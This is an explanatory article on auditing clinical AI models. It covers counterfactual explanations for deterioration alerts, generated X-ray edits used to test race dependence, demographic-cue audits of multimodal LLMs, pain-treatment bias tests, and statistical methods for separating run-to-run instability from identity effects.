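The LLMs' predictions followed clinical severity fairly well when the input was mostly vital signs, but much less well when it was a realistic note. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in those notes dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is reasonable, because a heart rate of 120 adds less to a doctor's assessment when the patient is known to have advanced cancer. But dilution doesn't explain why a third of the predictions moved the wrong way.

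On raw notes, Phi4-14B's predictions moved in the right direction more often than any other model's, but its accuracy was the worst. The movements were usually so small that fewer than 1% of its decisions changed. Accuracy is also a poor guide because only 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would score 93%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 93% on the template notes, and its other results are almost exactly what predicting survival for everyone would produce.

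Averages made the models look more consistent than they were. The researchers also checked whether the average prediction rose steadily with each step in severity. GPT-OSS-120B's average did so on raw notes, even though more than a third of its individual predictions moved in the wrong direction. LLaMA-3.3-70B's predictions changed substantially even after edits that left the severity unchanged.

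As in van Aken and colleagues' study, models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. On template notes, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B each predicted the length of stay correctly for 28% of patients. Qwen's predictions moved in the correct direction after 81.5% of edits, and GPT-OSS's after 51.2%, about what chance would give. (Neither was much use for the task itself, since guessing among the four ranges would be right 25% of the time.)

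Editing gender or race had a smaller average effect than editing age, but it changed up to 23% of decisions in some comparisons. Where the differences were statistically significant, most of the models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for white, Asian and female patients.

Some of the wrong directions may come from flaws in the benchmark. The benchmark classifies a systolic blood pressure of 120 to 139 as "high", and the average patient in the data had 129. A rise from 115 to 125 therefore counts as a deterioration, though few intensive-care doctors would worry about it. The edits can also produce impossible readings. The woman with lung cancer has a blood pressure of 118/51, and an edit that lowers only the first number to 40 gives 40/51. The first number is the peak pressure and the second is the trough, so the first can't be lower. All eight LLMs date from 2024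 or 2025, and current ones may do better on both kinds of note.

### Searching for the change that would cancel an alert

Pias and colleagues used gradient ascent to generate worsening patients as hard test cases. The search for a counterfactual explanation is closely related, but it aims to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's output.

The search is an optimisation problem. Let x be the patient's data, x′ the altered data, f the risk model and t the alert threshold. To explain an alert, the software looks for the x′ that minimises

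Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ + λk, subject to f(x′) < t and x′ being possible.

The sum keeps x′ close to the patient's original values. It adds up the changes to each variable j, divided by that variable's typical spread sⱼ so that changes in different units, such as heartbeats and years, can be compared. The number of variables changed is k, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes changing more variables. The condition f(x′) < t requires the change to cancel the alert.

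"Possible" is the hardest part to define. Usually the auditor holds some variables, such as age, constant and sets permitted ranges for the others. The search can also require x′ to resemble real patients. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues estimate how common each combination of values is and reject any x′ that falls below a set frequency. *GradCFA* (2026) instead measures the distance from x′ to the most similar real cases.

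Here is an invented example. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* describes a tool, developed with data from a hospital in Queensland, that gives staff up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Suppose a simple tool for the same purpose calculates

z = −4.5 + 0.15(breaths − 16) + 0.03(heart rate − 80) + 0.25(97 − oxygen) + 0.06(age − 60)

and converts it to a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It sends an alert at 0.20 or above. A 70-year-old man takes 26 breaths a minute, with a heart rate of 110 and an oxygen saturation of 93%. His z is −4.5 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.6 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.378 and an alert. To cancel it, z has to fall below −1.386. The typical spreads are 4 breaths, 15 heartbeats, 2 percentage points of oxygen and 15 years.

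| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age from 70 to 55 | 0.198 | 1.0 |
| Breaths from 26 to 20 | 0.198 | 1.5 |
| Breaths from 26 to 22, heart rate from 110 to 98 | 0.188 | 1.8 |
| Heart rate from 110 to 80 | 0.198 | 2.0 |
| Oxygen from 93% to 97% | 0.182 | 2.0 |

Without constraints, the search would report that the alert would not have gone off if the man had been 15 years younger, which is true but doesn't help his nurse. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* includes a similar explanation, which turns a low-risk patient into a high-risk one partly by making the person older. With age locked, the search would instead report that a breathing rate of 20 would have prevented the alert. If few real patients have that breathing rate with a heart rate of 110, a plausibility rule might reject this answer in favour of the combined change,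 which alters two variables and is further from the man's original data.

*CountARFactuals* (2024) notes that closeness and realism can conflict in this way. One answer is to let the user choose among trade-offs instead of fixing the relative importance of each aim in advance. The software package in *counterfactuals* (2023) includes a search that returns a set of options for this purpose, each of which could improve on one aim only by getting worse on another.

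The explanation describes the model and should not guide treatment. A sedative could slow the man's breathing to 20 breaths a minute and cancel the alert while leaving him sicker. If his breathing slowed to six breaths a minute, which is an emergency, this model would lower his score to 0.03 because its formula treats slower breathing as better at every rate. Limiting the search to 12 to 20 breaths a minute would keep that absurd answer out of the explanation but would also hide the fault, so an auditor looking for dangerous blind spots should also run the search without the limit.

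### Different explanations for similar patients and similar models

Suppose another model sends an alert when systolic blood pressure is 90 or below, or 180 or above. Two patients have readings of 134 and 136, so neither triggers an alert. The smallest change that would trigger one is a fall to 90 for the first patient and a rise to 180 for the second. A two-point difference, smaller than the error of many blood pressure cuffs, changes the threshold in the explanation from 90 to 180.

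Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that any method that returns only the nearest change, even one that searches perfectly, gives unstable answers when a patient lies midway between two thresholds. Searches that rely on random starting points or small local steps add further instability.

Artelt and colleagues measure the instability by adding small random changes to a patient's data, repeating the search and calculating how far the explanations move. For a model that draws one straight boundary through d inputs, with random noise of variance 1 in each, they prove that the average squared distance between the original explanation and the new one is d − 1, which is 16 for a model with 17 inputs. Most of that distance arises because the altered patients start from different values, while the direction of the recommended change stays the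 same. An auditor should therefore compare the recommended changes as well as the values they lead to.

Changing the model can change the explanation for the same patient. A second deterioration tool could have weights of 0.09 for breaths and 0.05 for heart rate, with everything else as before. It would give the 70-year-old man the same score, 0.378. It could also be just as accurate overall, since breathing and heart rate often rise together and either can stand in for the other. But its nearest explanation would be a heart rate of 92, with no change in breathing. If the man's breathing slowed to 20, as the original tool's explanation suggests, the second tool would still give him a score of 0.26 and send an alert.

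Real models, like Pias and colleagues' logistic regression and LSTM, can disagree because they respond differently to individual vital signs, even when their totals are similar. A model retrained on newer data can disagree with its earlier version in a similar way. According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022), the counterfactuals closest to the original input are less likely to remain valid when the model changes than those that lie among real cases.

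Even a single model can produce several different sets of changes that would alter its prediction. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, researchers locked age and sex and asked for four sets of changes that would move a patient from "cirrhosis" to "healthy donor". Two of them altered only cholesterol, creatinine, total protein and a liver enzyme. Another also lowered a different liver enzyme. For one patient, the changes included a rise in bilirubin, a substance that usually builds up when the liver fails. Locking age and sex did not prevent this, and only someone with medical knowledge would notice it.

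Requiring explanations to resemble real patients tends to make them more stable, as Artelt and colleagues found and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, confirms from other work. But strict requirements can also make explanations harder to find. *PACE* (2026) compared search methods on 1,000 records from an income dataset. Methods without strict rules more often found a change that altered the prediction, but many of the changes they found were infeasible. The strict method never broke the feasibility rules, but it failed to find an answer more often. A hospital that adopts strict constraints should therefore expect some alerts to come with no explanation.

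Reporting several changes deals with the problem of the midway patient. Leofante and Potyka consider a search that returns the smallest change and every other change that is larger by no more than a set margin. With a margin of five points, the patient at 134 gets the values 85 to 90 and 180 to 183, and the patient at 136 gets 87 to 90 and 180 to 185. Both lists contain 90 and 180. They also contain many near-duplicates, and with many variables a list can become endless, so Leofante and Potyka's practical method keeps only changes that differ enough from one another. In their experiments, it gave more stable explanations than DiCE, a widely used tool that also returns several changes.

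Repeating the search across models can find a change that works in all of them. For the 70-year-old man, reducing his breathing rate to 22 and his heart rate to 98 lowers the score to 0.188 in both deterioration tools. This change is a distance of 1.8 from his original values, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 for the changes that work in only one tool.

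## Image classifiers tested with altered X-rays

An image classifier is a model that assigns labels such as "enlarged heart" to a picture. A chest X-ray, unlike a patient's record, has no race or sex field to change, but a classifier may still respond to the patient's race and sex. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to tell Black patients' chest X-rays from white patients'. It reached an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People cannot tell these X-rays apart, and researchers don't know exactly how neural networks do it.

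To test whether a disease classifier uses race, the auditor needs a second version of an X-ray, with the same heart, lungs and disease but the visual signs of another race. No such X-ray exists, so software has to generate it, and an error in the software can look like bias in the classifier.

Ma and colleagues test for a property called counterfactual invariance. A classifier has it if, for any two values a and a′ of the attribute,

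E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z].

Here ŷ is the prediction, A is race, and Z is everything else that shapes the image, such as anatomy and machine settings. The term do(A = a) means setting race to a while keeping Z the same, which differs from selecting patients who already belong to that group. The equation requires the average prediction to stay the same when only race changes. It closely resembles counterfactual fairness, but applies to an image instead of a patient's record.

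The equation rests on a very simple causal model in which each X-ray is x = g(a, z), where g is an unknown process that combines race (a) with the other factors (z). Ma and colleagues assume that z is independent of race, that software can recover z from an X-ray, and that it can learn g well enough to recreate the X-ray with a different a.

### Generating and testing the new versions

The software works in four steps:

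1. An encoder network compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers, the code z₀.
2. A second network, m, shifts the code to z₀ + λ·m(z₀)/‖m(z₀)‖. The network chooses the direction, and λ sets the distance. The researchers train m so that the shifted code reveals as little as possible about the patient's race.
3. A diffusion model adds random noise to the shifted code, then removes it step by step, guided by whichever race label the auditor has chosen.
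4. A decoder network turns the result back into an X-ray.

The auditor repeats this with the labels "Asian", "Black" and "white" and runs the disease classifier on all three versions of each scan. The auditor then calculates one quantity from a single version and another from all three, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the two quantities differ on average across the scans. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the classifier depends on race.

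The proof behind the test uses a property of variance. Suppose a classifier gives the three versions risks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average of the squares is 0.57, and the square of the average is 0.49. The two are equal only when all three risks agree, so the gap of 0.08 measures how much the prediction varies with race. (The published formula adds up the values for the three versions without averaging them. Taken literally, it would reject a classifier that never changed its answer, but the results suggest that the researchers' code does not work this way.)

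Ma and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, where they could calculate how much each classifier really depended on the attribute. They then used two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each collection, they trained ten neural network designs to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and saved ten versions of each network.

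The researchers scored each classifier by the share of cases in which setting the attribute left its expected prediction unchanged, and they called classifiers that scored below 0.8 biased. The table shows how often the test flagged these classifiers and how often it flagged the others.

| Data | Classifiers | Flagged, score below 0.8 | Flagged, score 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1,000 | 96.1% | 22.0% |
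| CheXpert | 100 | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 100 | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The researchers count the last column as false alarms. A test at this significance level should flag only about 5% of truly invariant classifiers, but some of the extra flags may be correct, because a classifier that scores 0.8 changes its prediction in a fifth of cases. Simpler tests, which compared how often the classifiers reported disease in each racial group, missed many more of the low-scoring classifiers.

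The results on real X-rays are weaker evidence than those on artificial data. Nobody knows how much a real classifier depends on race, so Ma and colleagues estimated the scores using the generator's own codes. If the generator confuses race with disease, that error can affect both the test and the scores.

Every classifier scored below 0.8 for pleural effusion in both collections. The classifiers may all have used race to detect the fluid, or the generator may have changed the fluid when it changed the race label. Which explanation is correct cannot be determined from the scores.

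### Checking what else the generator changed

Ma and colleagues checked their generator in several ways. A separate network classified 89% to 94% of the altered X-rays as the intended race. For networks that had separated real X-rays by race with an AUROC of at least 0.96, the AUROC dropped to between 0.55 and 0.59 when altered X-rays replaced one of the groups. Another set of networks distinguished real X-rays from generated ones little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58.

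These checks show that the race signal changed and that the images look realistic, but not that each patient's disease stayed the same. The real-or-generated test used only healthy patients, so it could not have revealed damage to signs of disease. The researchers also reported a standard measure of realism, but it compares generated and real images as groups and would not detect a lung that had gained or lost fluid.

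Changing the race label could also change the signs of disease in the image if disease rates differ by race. Suppose half the X-rays come from Black patients and half from white patients, and 40% of the Black patients have enlarged hearts compared with 20% of the white patients. A code that records heart size accurately then also contains information about race, because a patient with an enlarged heart is twice as likely to be Black as white. To make the code independent of race, the software must discard some information about heart size. The diffusion model could then use the race label in place of the missing information, and draw enlarged hearts more often when the label is "Black".

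A classifier that correctly detected those hearts would fail the audit. A biased classifier could also pass if it unfairly lowered its scores for Black patients while the generator enlarged their hearts, because the two effects could cancel out. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator could cause either error, and they advise asking radiologists to examine the images. This check would be most useful if the radiologists recorded the disease in each X-ray without knowing which ones the software had altered.

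Other generators have produced errors of this kind. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), changing a patient's age in a chest X-ray also changed the pleural effusion. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports the reverse problem, where editing the disease also shifted the apparent race and sex, and proposes a method that reduces it. Whether a second change is an error depends on the causal model. As *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) explains, a causal counterfactual should change whatever the edited attribute influences and nothing else, but many medical imaging papers use "counterfactual" for any synthetic edit. If age makes effusion more likely, an older version of a patient might correctly have more fluid, but an auditor testing for age bias would still want the fluid held constant.

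In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by giving their generator the patient's effusion status as a separate input. They produced 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. To test whether the method could detect bias, they removed most of the men with effusion and most of the women without it from the data used to train some effusion classifiers.

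On the real CheXpert X-rays, the most sex-biased classifier and the ordinary one had nearly the same error score by the usual measure (0.443 and 0.444). When the researchers averaged each classifier's predictions over the 16 versions, the error was 0.614 for the biased one and 0.501 for the ordinary one. This is good evidence that generated images can reveal a bias that an accuracy test misses.

The flip rates are harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues applied classifiers and a generator trained on CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. The ordinary classifier's decision flipped between the real X-ray and an altered version 14.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the most sex-biased classifier and 17.4% for the most age-biased one. Since the ordinary classifier was not deliberately biased, deliberate bias does not explain most of the flips. Some may reflect a natural dependence on age or sex, and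 others may come from the generator's errors.

An auditor can measure the generator's own effect on decisions by regenerating each X-ray with the patient's attributes unchanged and counting how many decisions change. Ma and colleagues' test already controls for this effect because it compares the generated versions only with one another, not with the original.

### Dermatologists as interpreters

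Physicians had a much larger role in an earlier audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps already on sale to consumers.

The researchers trained a generator to make small, realistic changes to a photograph until the classifier called one version benign and another malignant. They did not choose which attribute to edit. The resulting images are a visual form of counterfactual explanation. Two dermatologists looked at thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and recorded which one looked more like melanoma and how the two versions differed.

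The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference and was consistently associated with "malignant" predictions. It appeared most often for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. This association could disadvantage patients with dark skin, although the darker areas were sometimes shadows or the edge of the lesion.

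A generator can change several features at once, so DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding separately. They used ordinary colour-editing software to make 20,260 images more or less pink. Making images pinker lowered the malignancy score from the DeepDerm classifier by as much as 0.17 and raised the score from one of the phone apps, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave says the pinkness could come from a photograph's lighting or colour balance, so the same mole could get a different result in different light.

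Colour is unusually easy to edit. No reliable tool could add an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without changing anything else, so most of the other findings depend on the generated pairs. Newer diffusion models may produce better pairs. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used such models to add signs of disease to images of healthy retinas while preserving the blood vessels, and specialists judged the results realistic.

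### Changing only the text beside the image

If a model takes text as well as images, an auditor can keep the image the same and change the patient details that accompany it. This avoids errors from the image generator, but it only tests whether the model responds to a stated race. A model could be unaffected by the word "Black" and still respond to signs of race in the image.

The largest audit of this kind is *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026). It tested three commercial LLMs on 705 panoramic dental X-rays, each with the same short history of a 42-year-old with three weeks of intermittent discomfort in the back teeth. Ten versions of the prompt combined five race or ethnicity labels with two sexes. Of two control versions, one listed race and sex as "Not stated" and the other left out those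 lines. Testing every version with each X-ray and model produced 25,380 assessments.

The table shows how often each recommendation changed when an identity replaced "Not stated". The figures in brackets, calculated from the study's counts, show how often the same recommendation differed between the two controls.

| Recommendation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
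| Invasiveness of treatment | 3.8% (5.2%) | 8.2% (11.1%) | 1.9% (2.3%) |
| Urgency | 3.2% (4.3%) | 0.2% (0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) |
| Pain management | 0.4% (0.6%) | 0% (0%) | 0.1% (0%) |
| Prognosis | 4.6% (6.0%) | 0.6% (0.6%) | 6.2% (5.2%) |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.0% (6.5%) | 45.6% (52.3%) | 9.7% (9.2%) |
| Diagnosis | 3.2% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Treatment plan | 4.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Type of referral | 3.8% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
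| Whether to refer to a specialist | 0.5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Whether to take more images | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |

GPT-5.4's confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons when the researchers added an identity, but it also changed for 52.3% of the X-rays when they deleted two uninformative lines. In most of the table, adding a race and sex altered the answers about as often as a trivial change in format. Saravi and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so it is unknown how often the answers would change if the same prompt were repeated. They set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces random variation but may not eliminate it.

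The direction of the changes is better evidence of an identity effect. Random changes should affect every label alike, so the researchers compared each label with "White" on the same X-rays. On a five-level scale, Claude's prognosis was on average 0.055 of a level worse when the label was "Black" and 0.029 better when it was "Asian". GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for patients labelled Hispanic, by 0.052 of a level, and Gemini did so for those labelled Black, by 0.026. These differences are statistically clear but small. A shift of 0.055 is equivalent to moving about one patient in 18 by one level.

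Diagnoses varied far more between models than with the patient's stated race or sex. When race and sex were not stated, Gemini's main diagnosis was an impacted tooth for 85.1% of the X-rays and GPT-5.4's for 83.8%, while Claude chose it for 2.6% and usually diagnosed deep decay. The dental experts who annotated the collection marked an impacted tooth in only 36.0% of the X-rays, so Gemini and GPT-5.4 often diagnosed one where the experts had not. A model this unreliable should not choose treatments, even if it treats every group equally.

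### Whether race can change on its own

Both kinds of audit change a patient's race and keep everything else the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu, among others, object that race cannot be changed on its own in this way, because it consists partly of social facts, such as how others treat a person and what opportunities that person has. If an auditor holds all of those facts constant, only a word or a skin tone is left to change, and it is no longer clear that the comparison is about race.

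This objection applies especially to Ma and colleagues' causal model. They describe race as "a social, political, and legal construct", but their equation x = g(a, z) treats race (a) as independent of everything else that determines the X-ray (z). An X-ray can record race only indirectly, through physical traces that are more common in one group of patients, perhaps from differences in bone, body size, untreated illness or the machines at the hospitals they use. If Black patients in a dataset have more advanced disease because they had worse access to doctors, the auditor has to decide whether that disease belongs to a or to z, a choice that can't be made from the pixels alone.

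One reply is that an audit can test how a model responds to a signal without describing what another person would have been like. Ma and colleagues call their race edit a "purely computational manipulation", and Saravi and colleagues call their labels "experimental cue tokens". On this view, the dental audit shows that the word "Black" made one model's prognoses slightly worse, and that finding doesn't depend on what race is.

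The reply works well for text, where the auditor knows which words changed. It is less convincing for generated X-rays, because the "signal" is whatever the generator has learned to associate with a race label, which may include disease. The reply also limits what the auditor can conclude. Saravi and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as sensitivity to demographic cues, not clinical bias. Anyone who calls the model's response unfair still has to argue that the cue should have made no difference, and that argument depends on the social and medical facts that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu want taken into account.

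### Separating fair from unfair paths

Path-specific causal fairness takes the connections between race and the rest of a person's life into account by dividing the effect of race into parts. Kashyap and colleagues applied it to models that predict four diseases from health records. The direct effect is what changes when race changes but the clinical record stays as it was. If W₀ is the record a patient would have as a white person, the direct effect of being Black is

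E[Ŷ(Black, W₀)] − E[Ŷ(white, W₀)].

The indirect effect comes from the change in the record, which could reflect differences in illness or care. A third part, the spurious effect, comes from factors that are associated with race but, in the model, not caused by it, such as how often a patient visits a doctor. Hospital staff can then decide which parts are acceptable for a given disease.

For schizophrenia, which doctors are known to overdiagnose in Black patients, the direct effect of race was 1.8 percentage points in the recorded diagnoses and 12.0 points in the model's predictions. Kashyap and colleagues therefore prioritized reducing it. For heart attacks, where women's symptoms often differ from men's, they targeted both the direct and the indirect effect of gender. One method removed the direct effect and lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.812 to 0.809. Another reduced the indirect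 effect by about half but lowered the AUROC to 0.757.

Kashyap and colleagues found in simulations that the estimates can be badly wrong when a record contains hundreds of variables. Their lupus results likely include such an error. They trained one model without race or gender, so changing only a patient's gender could not affect its predictions, and the direct effect should have been zero. The estimate was −8.9 percentage points, further from zero than the −3.8 for the model that did use gender. The error probably arose because the researchers had simplified the records to make the calculation feasible, and the discarded details still carried information about gender.

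Dividing up the effect does not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann and Hu, since the calculation still changes race while holding the record constant. But it makes the auditor state which facts stay fixed. Auditors face the same choice with X-rays. Ibrahim and colleagues' generator takes lung size as a separate input and holds it constant when changing a patient's sex, although men's lungs are larger on average. This is the right way to test whether a classifier responds to other signs of sex. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier would treat a typical woman would have to let lung size change too.

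## Pain treatment, and how often a model contradicts itself

No scan or blood test measures pain, so doctors judge it from what patients report and how they behave. Their treatment decisions differ by race. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than white patients to receive any painkiller, and Hispanic patients 30% less likely. False beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people may be part of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and trainee doctors held such beliefs, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. The evidence on sex is less consistent, but in one emergency department 45% of women received an opioid,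 compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores.

An LLM trained on text from this health system could learn the same pattern. *Q-Pain* was an early test for this. A clinician wrote 50 cases in which the patient should receive an opioid, so any refusal would be a mistake. Another five cases, in which the patient should not receive one, served only as examples. In one case, a 62-year-old with lung cancer has sudden back pain, and a scan shows a broken vertebra. The researchers presented each case with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and changed the patient's first name and pronouns to match.

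The study tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, and recorded how likely each model was to answer "No" when asked whether to offer the drug. GPT-3's average probability of "No" was highest for Black women, at 26.6%, and lowest for white men, at 24.8%, among the eight groups. The probability never exceeded 36.6% in any single case, so if GPT-3 had always given its more likely answer, it would have offered every patient the drug and the flip rate would have been zero.

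Eight groups allow 28 comparisons, and a few would probably look significant by chance. Logé and colleagues therefore lowered the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002 (0.05 divided by 28), and 13 comparisons still passed. GPT-3 did respond to identity, but it is less clear that it had learned doctors' bias. GPT-2 was most likely to refuse Asian men, which doesn't match the human pattern. *Q-Pain* also had no version of each case that left out race and sex, so the researchers could not tell whether a shift of less than two percentage points was larger than any small change of wording would cause. A later re-analysis used paraphrases to check this.

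### Running the same case ten times

An LLM usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates. A model that gives "No" a probability of 26% will answer "No" in about one run in four, so two runs of the same case will often give different answers. Auditors can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly, as Logé and colleagues did. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) reused their cases and also read the probabilities, to avoid many repeated runs. This method only works if the question has a few short answers and the auditor has access to the probabilities. Otherwise, the auditor has to measure how often the model's answer changes between runs.

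*Instability Floors* measured how often an agent, an LLM that works through a case in several steps, contradicts itself when the input stays the same. The agent assigned an urgency level, ordered tests, read the results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed drugs and arranged follow-up. The researchers wrote 16 cases and ran each one ten times unchanged. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases with six yes-or-no decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model's decisions differed in 374 of them, an instability floor of 8.7%.

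The table shows the floor for each decision and model.

| Decision | Qwen3 4B | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Refer to another service | 0% | 3.7% | 7.5% | 0% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
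| Assign ESI level 1 or 2 | 0% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 26.5% | 43.9% | 31.0% |
| Admit to hospital | 3.5% | 4.2% | 14.2% | 4.6% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 10.4% | 20.0% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 14.9% | 18.1% |
| All six | 2.5% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 21.5% | 23.7% |

Model size does not explain the differences in their floors. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, have the lowest and highest floors. An auditor can't use a floor measured on another model, or on another decision by the same model.

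Some disagreement may come from the question rather than the model. The researchers gave no criteria for when to advise caution with controlled substances, so the agent could reasonably interpret the question differently each time. Excluding that question lowers the main model's floor to 6.8%.

The floor also depends on the cases. The main model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. An audit with more borderline cases would have a higher floor. An earlier version of the study, with four cases, put the floor at 13.6%.

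A small pilot shows how easily this instability could pass for bias. The researchers ran four cases once for each patient description. When they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions differed from those for the original description. When they repeated the original description word for word, 5 of 24 differed. (A difference in the wording of one prompt makes the pilot unreliable as a measurement of either.)

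When an agent writes in patients' records, the clinical details can vary as well as its yes-or-no decisions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested two small models on 50 tasks, such as recording a reading or requesting a referral, in a simulated records system. They ran each task five times with identical inputs. At an ordinary level of randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28 it changed a clinical detail, such as a test, a recorded value or a dose.

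Much of this variation did not show up in the accuracy score, because in 22 of the 43 tasks the agent failed all five times but in different ways. This is evidence about weak agents, since Llama passed only 18% of its runs. No agent in the study succeeded every time on a task while changing what it ordered.

### What an identity edit adds to the flip rate

Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability p for the original case and q for the edited one, and the auditor runs each version once. The decision flips if the model recommends the opioid only for the original or only for the edited version:

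flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the edited version with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q².

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore

flip rate = average floor + (q − p)².

If the edit has no effect, p and q are equal and the flip rate equals the floor. An effect raises the flip rate only by the square of its size, which is much smaller than the effect itself.

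Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability 0.50 when the patient is labeled "white" and 0.60 when the patient is labeled "Black". The floors, the rates at which two runs with the same label disagree, are 0.50 and 0.48, so their average is 0.49. The flip rate between labels exceeds that average by the square of the 0.10 effect, which is 0.01, so it is 0.50. Ten more patients in every hundred would get the drug because of the label, but the flip rate would rise only one percentage point above the average floor. In an audit of 1,000 cases, chance alone moves a flip rate of 0.50 by about 1.6 points in either direction, so the auditor would probably not notice the effect.

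An auditor who measured the floor only for the original version would see no excess, because that floor is also 0.50. The flip rate can even be lower than the original's floor. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.70, the original's floor would be 0.48 and the flip rate 0.46. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair. *Instability Floors* recommends measuring the floor for both versions, separately for each decision. It also recommends mixing the runs of the two versions in random order, so that a change in the model during the audit doesn't affect only one of them.

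### Testing the direction of changed decisions

The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 1,000 cases where the probability of getting the opioid is 0.60 under the label "Black" and 0.50 under the label "white", about 300 patients would get it only under "Black" (0.60 × 0.50) and about 200 only under "white" (0.50 × 0.40). If the label had no effect, each of those 500 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 100,000 audits.

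This is the exact McNemar test, a signed paired test. It ignores the cases where the decision stayed the same. If n decisions changed and k of them went in the more common direction, the p-value is

p-value = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (When the split is exactly even, the p-value is 1.) The test doesn't require the auditor to know the floor, and one run of each version is enough. But it does need enough changed decisions. With four, the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125, so a decision in the four-case pilot could not have produced a significant result even if every case had flipped the same way.

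Auditing a steady model takes more test cases, because fewer of its decisions change. If the label has no effect, an auditor would need 289 cases to expect 25 changed decisions at a floor of 8.7%, and 1,125 cases at a floor of 2.2%. *Instability Floors* includes a simulation, based on the main model's floor data, of how often the test would detect an edit that raised every probability by 0.10. The test detected the effect in 14.6% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44.2% with 100 and 94.4% with 300.

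The test can miss effects that cancel out. When the simulated edit raised the probability by 0.10 in half the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the test found an effect in only 5.2% of audits with 300 cases, about what chance would produce. This could happen if a model gave Black patients more opioids for cancer and fewer for back pain. To find effects in individual cases, the auditor has to run both versions of each case many times and compare the probabilities.

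### Temperature and majority voting

Setting an LLM's temperature to zero before an audit can reduce how often it contradicts itself, but doesn't always eliminate the problem. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In *Instability Floors*, this setting reduced the floor to zero for three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. A model on a commercial server, gpt-oss-20b, still gave conflicting answers in about 2% of comparisons.

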